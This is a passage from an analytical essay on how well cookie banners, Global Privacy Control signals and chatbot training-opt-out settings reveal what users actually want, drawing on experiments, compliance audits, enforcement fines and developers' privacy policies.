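| User chooses once in the browser | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

Choosing once in the browser leaves users about $3.70 a week better off than the best banner does, almost entirely because it saves time. Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each baseline banner during ordinary browsing. At 53 sites a week, that adds up to about six and a half minutes, or $4 at the average US wage of $36 an hour. Discerners lose the chance to decide site by site, but they value the time saved more.

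The row in which the browser refuses everywhere shows how much the result depends on time. Acceptors do better than with the best banner ($4.76 against $3.10), even though the browser gives the opposite of the answer they want on every site. So the model is strong evidence that banners waste people's time, but little evidence on whether a browser setting would record their wishes more accurately, which the next section discusses. People do seem to want such a setting. In the final survey, 62.4% preferred a tool that would answer all banners for them, and 13.4% preferred to answer site by site. In France, 62% of Bielova and colleagues' participants said they would be willing to use something similar.

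The result doesn't depend on assuming that people value their time highly. According to Lin, the best banner would match the browser setting only if people valued their time at about $3.10 an hour. Other assumptions look more doubtful. In the model, everyone makes a choice in the browser, nobody designs that screen to steer them, and every site would otherwise have shown a banner, which many US sites don't. The result also depends on websites obeying the setting and not asking again. Jin suggests that they might get round it with new pop-ups or with fingerprinting (recognising a browser by its technical characteristics), and says that similar workarounds appeared after Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking.

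According to a summary of the May 2026 version of the paper by Farronato and colleagues, browser-level controls improve welfare 150% more than a ban on manipulative designs. That percentage comes from comparing $6.63 with $2.65, but it doesn't mean much because the zero point is arbitrary. It is safer to give the difference, which is about $4 a week.

The comparison between the two defaults is much less certain. An acceptance default comes out ahead by only 7 cents a week on average, and it leaves rejectors a dollar worse off. The comparison also depends on what people think closing the banner does, and the paper is inconsistent about this. According to the results section, 52% thought closing meant refusing and 22% thought it meant accepting, but the description of the model reverses these shares. This may be only an error in the text. If the estimation itself used the reversed shares, the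 ranking of the two defaults could change, though the browser-level result would probably still hold.

### Who agreed to take part

Of the 1,227 people who started the study, 563 were in the main sample. All of them used Chrome, took part in paid research and were willing to install an extension that recorded their browsing for a week. People who strongly object to tracking are unlikely to sign up for that, so the true share of rejectors in the US is probably higher than 18%. Participants also knew researchers were watching, and a week is too short to show how people adapt.

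To check for this, Farronato and colleagues ran another survey in autumn 2025 with 320 of the original participants, 471 other Americans and 471 people in the EU. Lin reports that the groups had very similar views. On average, respondents rated the importance of controlling who can see information about their browsing at 4.38 out of 5. Between two banners, 95.3% preferred the one with a visible reject button, and 73.3% rated a browser-level control above their favourite banner.

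This is reassuring about the comparison with Europe but less so about selection, because the new respondents also came from Prolific. The survey measured attitudes, which predicted clicks poorly in the original experiment. Participants who said they valued privacy highly were only 7 points more likely to reject all cookies, so two groups that give the same survey answers may still click differently.

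### Six French banners

Bielova and colleagues had a larger sample and a more artificial setting. They worked with staff of the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, which wanted evidence for its decisions about banner design. Their 3,947 participants in France thought they were taking part in market research. Each visited three invented online shops and looked up facts about a product, with a chance to win a €10 voucher for correct answers. On the first two sites, each participant saw one of six banners. On the third, everyone saw the neutral banner, with equal buttons.

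| Banner on the first two sites | Refused or customised on the first site | Refused or customised on the third site |
|---|---|---|
| Equal buttons | 17% | 19% |
| Refusal on a second screen | 4% | 10% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | about the same |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Buttons that mention tracking | 47% | 36% |
| Traffic-light colours and symbols | 38% | 27% |

Moving refusal to a second screen cut refusals by about three-quarters, as it did on the assigned sites in the American experiment. Among Nouwens and colleagues' 40 participants, it cut them by about half. Grassl and colleagues' null result now looks like the exception, and their small sample may explain it.

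The French results suggest that colour can matter. Highlighting "decline" doubled refusals, while highlighting "accept" had no effect in France and almost none in the US. This is probably because most people already click "accept" without thinking, so making it brighter adds nothing, while an unfamiliar bright "decline" gets their attention. Farronato and colleagues tested a reject button listed first, but not a highlighted one.

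Wording shows a similar pattern. Habib and colleagues (2022) compared "accept" and "decline" buttons with more specific labels such as "necessary only" and found no significant effect in the US. The blunter French labels, "accept to be tracked" and "continue without being tracked", nearly tripled the share of people who refused or customised. People also spent 5.7 seconds on that banner, compared with 4.1 on the neutral one.

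It isn't obvious which of these banners comes closest to what people want, so Bielova and colleagues compared them with a survey at the end of the experiment. In the survey, 52% said they were comfortable sharing data online even without knowing how it would be used, and 31% said they were not comfortable sharing it in any way. The researchers concluded that between 31% and 48% should refuse or customise if banners worked well. Only 17% did so with the neutral banner, compared with 34% to 47% with the three unusual banners, which is within the expected range.

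That is a sensible benchmark, but a banner can produce the right number of refusals from the wrong people. If a bright "decline" button draws everyone's attention equally, some comfortable people will refuse and some uncomfortable people will still accept, and the total will look fine. A better test would check whether the people who refused had said they were uncomfortable. The satisfaction figures are somewhat encouraging. When participants were reminded of their choice, 64% of those who had seen the tracking labels or the traffic lights were satisfied with it, compared with 54% for the neutral banner and 44% for the hidden refusal. But participants may say what they think researchers want to hear, as Bielova and colleagues acknowledge.

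The last column of the table makes it hard to read preferences from even a neutral banner. Everyone saw the same banner on the third site, yet the share who refused or customised ranged from 10% to 36% depending on what they had seen a few minutes earlier. Nobody measured the effect later, so it may fade quickly. But most internet users have spent years clicking through banners that make accepting easy, and a baseline acceptance rate of 61–65% may partly reflect that habit. Earlier banners could also have affected later choices in the American experiment, in which each participant saw a random mixture of designs. Farronato and colleagues found no carryover between banners in their pilot tests, but if there was some, each design's effect in their table partly includes the effects of the others.

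### "Pay or okay"

Some publishers go further than hiding the option to refuse and charge for it. A "pay or okay" banner lets visitors either accept tracking or buy a subscription. According to noyb, a Vienna privacy organisation that campaigns against these banners, 99.9% of people consent when they see one. Its campaign gives it a reason to publicise a striking figure, though a publisher could cite the same figure as proof that readers don't mind.

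Neither interpretation is safe. In the French survey, 31% of people were uncomfortable sharing their data in any way. If the same share of visitors to a "pay or okay" site feel this way, nearly all of those uncomfortable visitors still consent. The consent rate is even higher than when the refuse option is hidden, in which case 4% of French participants still found it or customised their choice. When 999 people in 1,000 give the same answer, each answer carries at most about 0.01 bits of information, on average, about the person who gave it.

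When a reader accepts tracking instead of paying a few euros a month, her consent shows that she prefers tracking to a subscription, but the publisher learns almost nothing about whether she would choose it over ordinary advertising. Economists might object that consent under a price is still a real choice, and that perhaps she doesn't mind tracking much if she won't pay to avoid it. People make the same argument about shoppers who wouldn't give up $2 for an anonymous gift card, and it is partly right. But subscribing also means creating an account, handing over payment details and remembering to cancel, and she may want only one article. She also can't choose advertisements without tracking, which would be the natural option for someone who accepts that newspapers need income but doesn't want advertisers to follow her.

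High consent rates may not even benefit the companies that collect the data. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2025) studied how banner design affects consumer data and found that maximising consent can make the sample less representative in some situations. A company that wants to learn about its customers from their data should therefore care about who consents as well as how many do.

### What happens after a refusal

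Finding and pressing the reject button is the most informative answer a visitor can give through a banner, but whether it has any effect depends on software she can't see. Farronato and colleagues told their participants that the extension would try to pass on their choices, and that a website would then "decide whether to continue tracking you based on your choice".

Tang and colleagues (2025), among other researchers, have found that some websites set cookies after visitors reject them. This isn't always a violation, since "reject all" normally leaves essential cookies in place, such as the one that keeps track of the items in a shopping basket. Setting advertising or tracking cookies after a refusal is a violation, but visitors have no practical way to tell these cookies from essential ones.

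The publisher may not know either. Many publishers rent their banner from a consent management platform, and the refusal may reach the advertising companies on the page late or not at all, for the reasons Zimmeck and colleagues gave. A publisher can install a banner in good faith and still set advertising cookies because the banner is badly configured. Researchers reported at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction, that a website's compliance was linked to the platform it used. Some platforms may make better software, or careful publishers may choose different platforms from careless ones, and the link alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

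The platforms also influence what visitors choose. Sylwestrzak (2026), in *The Behavioural Implementation of Privacy Regulation*, examined consent interfaces in Poland, France and the Netherlands, along with a global benchmark. She concludes that how hard it is to refuse depends on how the interface presents refusal as well as on whether the option exists, and that intermediary systems help determine this. If a platform's standard template puts "reject" on a second screen, every publisher who accepts the template makes refusing harder, whether or not they intended to.

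Regulators have mostly pursued the websites. The CNIL has fined several companies for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them, and French case law now requires a way to refuse on the first screen. Pressure on the platforms could reach more sites at once, because a platform that changes a template or default changes it for all its customers. For now, two publishers can show Ruth the same two buttons, but her refusal may stop tracking on only one of the sites because the publishers bought different software.

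## Does one browser-wide signal express a preference better?

A browser-wide signal would give both publishers the same answer from Ruth, whatever banner software they had bought. It would also save her time, as the banner experiments found. But it might not reflect her wishes more accurately than a click does, because a browser company can turn the signal on for millions of people who never asked for it. That possibility contributed to the failure of Do Not Track, and US states still disagree about such defaults.

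### How Do Not Track failed

In 2007 consumer and privacy organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for a national Do Not Track list modelled on the national Do Not Call list for telephone marketing. Two privacy advocates, Chris Soghoian and Sid Stamm, then wrote a Firefox plug-in that added a Do Not Track header to the browser's requests. By 2012, according to Zimmeck's history of the signal, Microsoft had built it into Internet Explorer, and advertisers, browser makers and consumer groups were negotiating a standard at the W3C.

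Microsoft then announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that the choice belonged to the user. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, had promised the US government only that its members would honour signals that browsers didn't send by default, and it told companies they could ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Some supporters of the signal also disliked the default. Mozilla had left Do Not Track off in Firefox because it wanted the signal to represent "a choice made by the person behind the keyboard". Roy Fielding, one of the standard's editors, wrote a patch called "Apache does not tolerate deliberate abuse of open standards", which made Apache, a popular web server program, ignore Internet Explorer 10's signal. Apache dropped the patch a few weeks later, but Zimmeck thinks the damage was already done.

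Fielding had a point, since a signal that every copy of a browser sends shows only which browser someone uses. But his patch also discarded real refusals, because a user who would have turned the signal on herself sent the same header as one who had never heard of it. Advertisers also argued that a default signal reflected the browser maker's decision rather than the user's, yet when a browser came with the signal off, they took the user's silence as permission to track her.

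Zimmeck calls Microsoft's decision "fateful", but his account also points to the simpler explanation that no law required anyone to obey Do Not Track. A California law in force since 2014 only made websites disclose how they respond to the signal, and most disclosed that they ignore it. If the default had been the main obstacle, websites should have been readier to honour the signal from Firefox, where users had to turn it on. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, an earlier and much more detailed system, let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could act on. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes that system's failure to a lack of enforcement too. Companies were free to ignore both systems, so their failures don't show whether a simple signal works better than a detailed one.

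### What the law added

GPC is almost the same signal as Do Not Track, but it has legal backing. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents opt out of the sale or "sharing" of their personal information, where sharing means disclosing it for advertising based on a person's activity across different sites. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a draft of the state's new rules, would require a valid signal to use a format that businesses commonly recognise. The supplier of the browser or tool would also have to make clear to the user that the signal opts her out. A business that receives a valid signal couldn't demand extra information from her before complying.

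The Act has limits that matter for the evidence on compliance. It applies only to businesses that are large or depend heavily on selling data. Even after a visitor opts out, it lets a publisher keep sending data to a "service provider", a company whose contract forbids it to use the data for its own purposes.

Other states have followed. George and Dargan (2026), in *Global Privacy Control*, list twelve that require businesses to honour such signals, including Texas, Colorado and New Jersey. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025), California and Connecticut recognise opt-out signals in general, while Colorado recognises only those on an official list, which contains only GPC.

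### Whose choice is a default?

The states also differ on whether a browser may send the signal by default, as Microsoft's did. Colorado's privacy statute requires a signal to represent the consumer's "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice". Under the state's Rule 5.04, a browser that comes pre-installed on a device can't send the signal by default, even if the maker advertises the operating system as protecting privacy. But if a consumer installs a privacy tool herself, her decision to use it counts as her choice. The same browser's default signal could therefore be valid for a Coloradan who downloaded it and invalid for one whose laptop came with it. California has no such ban. Its attorney general's office has written that consumers can make the choice by using "privacy-by-design products or services".

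Zimmeck thinks California is right. He argues that people can express a choice by picking a product as well as by changing a setting. Apple sells its products partly on privacy, so its customers can reasonably expect Safari to protect them from the sale of their data. The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices, and whether advertising is deceptive depends on what an ordinary consumer would take from it. On his reading, Apple might deceive its customers by leaving the signal off, but under Colorado's rule it can't turn the signal on for them. He would resolve the conflict by treating the signal in such a browser as part of the product the customer chose, though the customer could still switch it off. A company that makes its money from data collection and makes no privacy promises would still need the user to act, so his argument wouldn't have justified the default signal in Internet Explorer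 10.

Buying an iPhone is weak evidence of a privacy preference. People buy iPhones for the camera, or because their family uses them, and Safari comes with the phone. The FTC's test works well for misleading advertisements, but it is a poor way to find out what somebody wants because it deliberately ignores whether a particular customer cared about privacy. The legal conflict also looks avoidable, since Apple could honestly ask each customer when she sets up her phone, which wouldn't deceive anyone. Zimmeck replies that customers shouldn't have to turn on something they already expect to be on. That is a fair complaint about convenience, but it doesn't show that a customer chose the setting.

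The accuracy of a default signal depends on how people get the browser, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people would refuse tracking if asked plainly. If 30 of those 300 download a privacy browser, and only 7 of the other 700 do, then 81% of its users are refusers, and a signal that is on by default will usually be right. But suppose 55% of refusers and 50% of everyone else buy a certain phone. Only 32% of its owners are refusers, barely more than the 30% in the whole population, so a default signal on the phone would be wrong about two owners in three. Colorado's distinction between installed and pre-installed software is crude, but it probably matches this difference fairly well.

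Leaving the signal off by default is no more neutral than turning it on, since the United States allows tracking unless people opt out. *Development of Opt-Out Preference Signal regulations* (2025), a letter from the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade association, urged California to prevent defaults that "pre-suppose consumer choices", but a signal that is off by default presupposes a choice too. Either default will be wrong for some people, so it matters how much each mistake harms them. In the model that Farronato and colleagues fitted to their banner experiment, a browser that accepts everywhere beats one that refuses everywhere by 83 cents per user per week, but it leaves those who strongly object to tracking $4.66 worse off. Those people are 18% of the model's users. If they were about 30%, and the other two types kept their relative sizes, the two defaults would do equally well.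 The study probably undercounted them, given how it recruited people, and 31% of Bielova and colleagues' French participants were uncomfortable sharing data in any way. Being uncomfortable isn't the same as objecting strongly, so this doesn't show that refusal is the better default, but it makes the case for acceptance look weak.

### New rules in California and Europe

California's AB 566, the Opt Me Out Act, leaves the default unchanged and requires browsers to offer the switch. It passed on October 8, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB566* (2025), and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Browser companies must explain how the signal works. The law protects them from liability if a website ignores it, according to IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal*.

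The switch should reach many more people. When Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* appeared in 2026, neither Chrome nor Safari had a GPC setting. Their users had to find an extension or move to a browser such as Firefox or Brave. A company can be fairly sure that anyone who goes to that trouble to send GPC means it. A switch in every browser will make refusing easier and bring in people with milder views, but companies still won't learn anything from it about people who never open the menu.

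The rules that go with the law are late. The California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, opened formal rulemaking on December 4, 2026, and will take comments until January 20, 2027 (CalPrivacy, 2026). The proposed rules would name GPC and require businesses to act on the signal before they start any tracking technology that sells or shares data. Apps are a larger gap. The current approach focuses on browsers and doesn't cover mobile apps or connected devices, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Ruth could refuse on the newspaper's website and still have to refuse again in its app.

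In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader rule in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would let people give consent, refuse it or object to processing by automated, machine-readable means, and websites would have to respect their choice. The draft exempted media companies to protect their advertising income, so a newspaper could have kept showing its consent banner. The proposal has not become law, and in August 2026 Zimmeck and colleagues called the article's future uncertain.

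A browser-wide yes is much harder to justify than a browser-wide no. Ruth can refuse all tracking without knowing which companies are involved. But consent under the GDPR has to be specific and informed, and if she accepts in advance on every site she will ever visit, she can't know who will receive her data or why. GPC can only be used to refuse, so it avoids this problem. Zimmeck suggests that EU law could treat it as withdrawing consent to behavioural advertising. That would fit the existing law, but people who don't send the signal would presumably still see banners, since European websites need consent before they can track them.

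### Whether websites obey

Researchers can't see what a company does with data on its own servers, so they look for traces in the browser. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, crawled 11,708 sites and checked four standard places where a site may record that a visitor has opted out. About a third of the sites that seemed to sell or share data had at least one of these records. Of that third, 44% (1,411 of 3,226) showed an opt-out in every record in December 2023, compared with 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April. The data don't show how the other two-thirds responded.

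Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, repeated the exercise from California in late 2025 on 7,896 popular sites. They also checked whether the signal reached two records that the advertising industry designed for passing on consent choices. When the browser sent GPC, the older record showed an opt-out on 46.6% of the sites that had it, and the newer one on 47.2%. Hausladen and colleagues had found only 15% for the newer record in April 2024. The two studies used different samples and may have counted opt-outs slightly differently, but a jump that large suggests some real improvement.

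A correct record is useful only if advertisers receive it, and 82.7% of the advertisers that Aziz and Wilson saw never received either record. But advertisers also receive the GPC header directly, so they can read the refusal on their own servers, where a crawler wouldn't see it. The number of tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit) on each site is therefore better evidence. Compared with an ordinary visit, 57–64% of sites loaded fewer pixels after an opt-out, and 5–7% stopped loading them altogether. But 29–38% loaded as many as before, or more. Some of this may be lawful, because some of the advertisers may have been working as service providers, which Aziz and Wilson couldn't see.

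They also found that refusing through a site's consent platform removed more advertising cookies than GPC did, and they conclude that using the platform was the most effective way for Californians to opt out in 2025. The choice Ruth has to repeat on every site therefore worked better than the signal designed to save her the trouble. This is probably because platforms block cookies more reliably when a visitor uses the platform's own button. Using both methods seems to work better than using either alone. In research that Zimmeck and colleagues cite, GPC at first cut certain persistent tracking cookies by 30% on average, and rejecting banners could remove a further 32% on later visits.

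For *Many Companies May Be Ignoring Opt-Out Requests Under State Privacy Laws*, Consumer Reports and researchers from Wesleyan University tested 40 online retailers with GPC switched on, looking for effects that shoppers would notice. Twelve retailers still appeared to show retargeted advertisements, which follow people to other websites after they have visited a shop. The sample is small, and both organisations helped to found GPC. But a retargeted advertisement is closer to what Ruth wants to avoid than a missing entry in a record.

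### The webXray audit

The harshest findings come from webXray, which, as Pixel Envy points out, sells its auditing tool to litigators looking for privacy violations. Its founder, Timothy Libert, worked on cookie policy at Google until 2023. In March 2026 webXray scanned 7,634 popular websites from a home internet address in California, once with GPC on and once with it off. According to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* (2026), 55% of the sites set advertising cookies even with GPC on.

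| Company | Share of sites where it was present | Advertising cookies set with GPC on | As a share of those set with GPC off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 77% | 11,021 | 86% |
| Microsoft | 35% | 7,550 | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 1,293 | 69% |

In the audit, Google set about 14% fewer cookies when GPC was on. The audit's last column gives this as an 86% "failure rate", which news reports misread as the share of opt-outs Google ignored. Each condition was scanned only once, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between visits.

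The Record's *Big tech fails to opt-out users requesting not to be tracked* reports that all three companies disputed the findings. Google attributed them to a "fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work" and said it honours opt-outs that advertisers and publishers pass on. Microsoft said it stops sharing data for personalised advertising when it receives GPC but needs some cookies for operational purposes. Meta called the research a "blatant marketing ploy" and said GPC restricts sharing, not collection. In The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds*, Libert replied that when he was at Google he knew more about its cookies than anybody else there.

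The companies are right that a cookie isn't proof of a violation. Aziz and Wilson, who don't sell a tool to lawyers, also note that the CCPA doesn't restrict cookies as such. Meta's answer is less convincing. Meta may be collecting data when its tracking code runs on a shop's page, but the shop is also disclosing its customer's visit to Meta, which can easily count as sharing. Meta says it requires advertisers to send only data they have the right to share. That leaves each shop to check for the signal, and according to the audit, the code Meta gives shops to install doesn't check for it.

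### Fines

Regulators have begun to act on the signal, mostly in California. The table lists cases from the state's attorney general and CalPrivacy. The amounts come from PPC Land, except the amount for Polaris, a vehicle maker, which comes from *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026).

| Company | Settlement | Penalty | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Attorney general |
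| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Attorney general |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | CalPrivacy |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Attorney general |
| PlayOn Sports | Early 2026 | $1.1 million | CalPrivacy |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | CalPrivacy |

Polaris ignored browser signals, and CalPrivacy saw Polaris's "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracking pixel. The joint investigation led to Minnesota's first enforcement action under its privacy law. California, Colorado and Connecticut had already announced a joint sweep in September 2025 for businesses that ignore the Global Privacy Control signal.

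These fines are small relative to the number of sites involved. WebXray estimated $5.8 billion in possible penalties by multiplying the average of six California settlements by the 4,170 sites that had set advertising cookies despite the signal. The six settlements actually totalled $8.3 million over nearly four years, or about $2,000 for each of the 4,170 sites. A site owner who expected to pay that much could reasonably decide to do nothing. Large companies face a greater risk than this average suggests, and a settlement can cost more than the fine. Disney, for example, must also run a compliance programme for three years, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026).

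### What one bit leaves out

Even where companies obey it, GPC can carry only one message, but that has practical advantages. The browser sends the header with its first request and always in the same place, which avoids the timing and storage problems of banner software. Zimmeck and colleagues counted 101 third parties whose code reads GPC but neither of the industry's consent records, so a refusal that a banner stores only in those records would not reach them. The newer industry record has 13 fields for California alone. According to Aziz and Wilson, 32.7% of the advertisers that read any of these signals checked GPC consistently, and only 17.9% checked the newer record.

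The American banner experiment found that willingness to accept cookies depends much more on the person than on the website, so one answer for all sites also suits most people better than a context-based theory of privacy might suggest. GPC does take some account of context, because it is a request that a site not pass on what a visitor did there, and keeping information in the setting where someone gave it is much of what Nissenbaum's theory requires.

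GPC still can't express a preference about who receives the data or why. Ruth might be glad for her newspaper to share her reading habits with a charity that studies local news, but appalled if it sold them to an insurer. State laws generally treat the sale of data and targeted advertising as two things that people can refuse, but GPC covers both, and Gilbert (2026), in *What to expect when you’re expecting the Global Privacy Control*, writes that the scope of the choice is an open question. People can turn the signal on for some websites and off for others. But if Ruth turns it off for a photography forum she wants to support, the forum receives no signal and can't tell that she made an exception for it.

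A browser-wide signal sometimes contradicts a more specific choice. Suppose Ruth changes her account settings with a shop to let it share her purchases, and a year later she switches on GPC. Under California's draft rules the shop must follow the signal, though it may tell her about the conflict and ask her to consent again. This seems safer than letting her earlier permission win, even though she gave it with a particular shop in mind and the draft rule may mean another pop-up. Otherwise any business could get round GPC by collecting permission in advance, perhaps through a banner that hides the button for refusing.

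Companies also have to work out whom the signal applies to. Ruth's laptop sends it, but her television doesn't. The draft rules apply it to the browser or device, to any profile linked to that browser or device, and to Ruth herself if the business knows who she is. Her wishes don't change when she switches devices, so the rules come closest to them when she has logged in. The shop therefore has to identify her to apply her preference across her devices.

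Since January 2026 California has also required websites to confirm that they have honoured the signal. In December 2025 the news site Ars Technica was already showing visitors the message "Global Privacy Control Applied", according to *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025). Banners rarely give this feedback. But Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC opt out UX fails or malicious compliance* that many sites confirm the signal through confusing cookie banners, so a visitor who switched on GPC to avoid banners may have to read one to find out whether it worked.

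## What does a chatbot's training setting tell its developer?

GPC doesn't clearly cover a developer that trains on its own users' chats, so anyone who wants to refuse has to use the chatbot's training setting. How much OpenAI can conclude from Ruth leaving that setting unchanged depends on whether anyone showed it to her and what she would have lost by turning it off.

### The main chatbots' settings

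Developers differ on both points. The table covers adults with personal accounts and is based mostly on the developers' help pages, including Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the source for Copilot's default and the row for Amazon's Nova.

| Chatbot | Control | If the user does nothing | What else changes if she refuses |
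|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Improve the model for everyone" | Chats may train models | Nothing; her chat history stays |
| Claude | "Help Improve our AI models" | New users choose at sign-up | Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days instead of five years |
| Gemini | "Keep activity" | Chats may train models | Gemini stops saving chats and loses some connected apps |
| Copilot | "Training on conversation activity", with a second switch for voice | Chats may train models | Nothing; personalisation can stay on |
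| Meta AI | No switch; an objection form in the EU | Chats may train models | – |
| Nova | None described in Amazon's policies | Chats probably train models | – |

Copilot's label is the plainest, since it names what the user is permitting. OpenAI's and Anthropic's labels name a benefit instead. King and colleagues object that "Improve the model for everyone" plays on users' guilt and presents the company's interest as the public's. That may be a little harsh, since training on chats presumably does improve the model, but the label gives users no reason to refuse. Google's control is named after saved activity, and its label mentions neither training nor improvement. This makes the control easy to misunderstand, and King and colleagues themselves write in one place that Google offers no clear way to opt out and in another that it does.

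Gemini's setting is also the one that takes useful features away from people who refuse. If a user turns it off, Google stops training on her future chats, but it also stops saving them to her history, disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace and disables the tasks that Gemini does in a remote browser. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis argues that this pushes people to leave the setting on even if they would rather not contribute. According to TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats*, Gemini has warned users that humans review some saved chats and told them how to prevent this. But someone who reads the warning and leaves the setting on may be doing so only to keep her chat history.

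Meta gives most users no training setting. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, reported in November 2025 that people who talk to Meta AI can't opt out of training. In the EU, according to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), users get notices in the app and by email with a link to a form for objecting to training. Meta doesn't train on private messages unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI, so one person could release another's messages without asking.

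Even a clear refusal covers less than a user might expect. Microsoft's opt-out, like OpenAI's, applies only to new conversations, and Microsoft can still use those new conversations for advertising and for improving its products in other ways. If a Gemini user sends feedback after opting out, Google may train on it and on the last 24 hours of her chats. Google may also keep chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if she deletes them. OpenAI may use sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive security work, even when the user has opted out. If someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, the training setting applies only to that browser.

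### How common training by default is

King and colleagues studied the six US companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links to narrower policies, and opening new accounts to find anything the chatbots linked to. They drew up a list of practices, based mainly on California's privacy law, and marked by hand where each document described one. A second researcher checked each person's marking.

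They conclude that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is firm for all but Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in Nova's interface that the company may use interactions to improve its services, "including AI models", but their summary table lists its default as not specified. Privacy policies are also limited evidence, because a company that says it "may" train on chats is reserving the right to do so, and outsiders can't see how much it does. Christakis later compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found the same default for all five, so the two studies together cover eight developers.

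### Anthropic's pop-up

Anthropic was the last of the six companies still asking users to opt in before it trained on their chats. In its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, the company wrote that it was "now giving users the choice" to let it do so. Users already had that choice under the old opt-in policy, as Wheeler noted, but Anthropic now asked everyone, with an answer already selected.

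Anthropic asked new users at sign-up, and existing users in a pop-up, whether it could use their chats and coding sessions for training. Existing users could put off deciding until October 8, 2025, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. According to a Verge article reposted by TechYes, the pop-up had a large heading announcing updates to Anthropic's terms and policies, and a big black "Accept" button. The training option was below the button in smaller print, beside a switch already set to "On".

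Agreeing therefore took one action and refusing took two. The same button also accepted the new terms, which a user had to do to keep using Claude, whatever she thought about training. In the French banner experiment, hiding the refusal had a large effect and brightening "accept" had none. Anthropic's design falls somewhere between the two, since the refusal was visible on the first screen but easy to miss. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many people turned the switch off.

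Still, a switch that is on is better evidence of what a user wants at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anyone who has kept using Claude since October 2025 has at least had the question on her screen, whereas OpenAI can't assume that Ruth has ever seen its switch. A switch that is off is slightly harder to interpret at Anthropic, because it also controls whether the company keeps chats for 30 days or five years. Some people may have turned it off because they object to long storage, not to training.

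### What an untouched setting means

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students work with a copy of ChatGPT. The students did tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts, using materials that contained names, addresses and social security numbers. They didn't know the study was about privacy. In the first session, the training setting was where ChatGPT normally has it, and nobody looked for it. In the second, a panel with a shortcut to the setting appeared whenever a student tried to send sensitive details.

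Four students then opted out. Five kept the default, most without giving a reason, and the tenth barely used the chatbot. One of the five explained that he had already removed most of the sensitive details. Another said "I would opt out of this", read a description that matched ChatGPT's own, and left the setting on. According to OpenAI's description, as King and colleagues quote it, sharing "makes ChatGPT better for you and everyone who uses it". That student may have learned something that changed her mind, or the wording may have steered her, but the recorded setting would be the same in either case.

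A developer looking at the first session would have seen ten switches set to "on", but at least four of them belonged to students who refused as soon as somebody showed them how. Of the eight who noticed the panel's privacy controls, four opted out of training. Ten students are too few to estimate a rate, and they had less at stake than usual because the details weren't their own.

Outside the laboratory, many people don't know there is anything to switch off. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of June 2026, 53% of 1,944 US adults didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. When told, 58% were uncomfortable with it and 30% were very uncomfortable. DuckDuckGo, which ran the survey itself, is a search company that markets itself on privacy and offers a rival chatbot service. Its sample also included people who don't use chatbots. Independent surveys fit the general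 picture. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, and a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. Neither figure is about training, so DuckDuckGo's 58% still needs an independent check.

No developer seems to have published the share of its users who turn training off, though each could easily count them. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites the nearest figure, from a survey of 211 users in which only 7% said they had opted out. The survey is small, and people may misremember whether they opted out.

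We can combine these numbers to estimate roughly how much a developer might learn when a user leaves the setting on. Suppose 58 users in 100 would rather not have their chats used, and seven turn the setting off, all of them from that group. Of the 93 who leave it on, 51 would still rather refuse. That is 55%, compared with 58% of all users. If only the 30 who were "very uncomfortable" really object, the share is 25% among those who leave it on, compared with 30% overall. The opt-out and discomfort figures come from different surveys, and discomfort isn't the same as a wish to refuse, but far more of the unwilling users would have to turn the setting off before leaving it on was good evidence of willingness.

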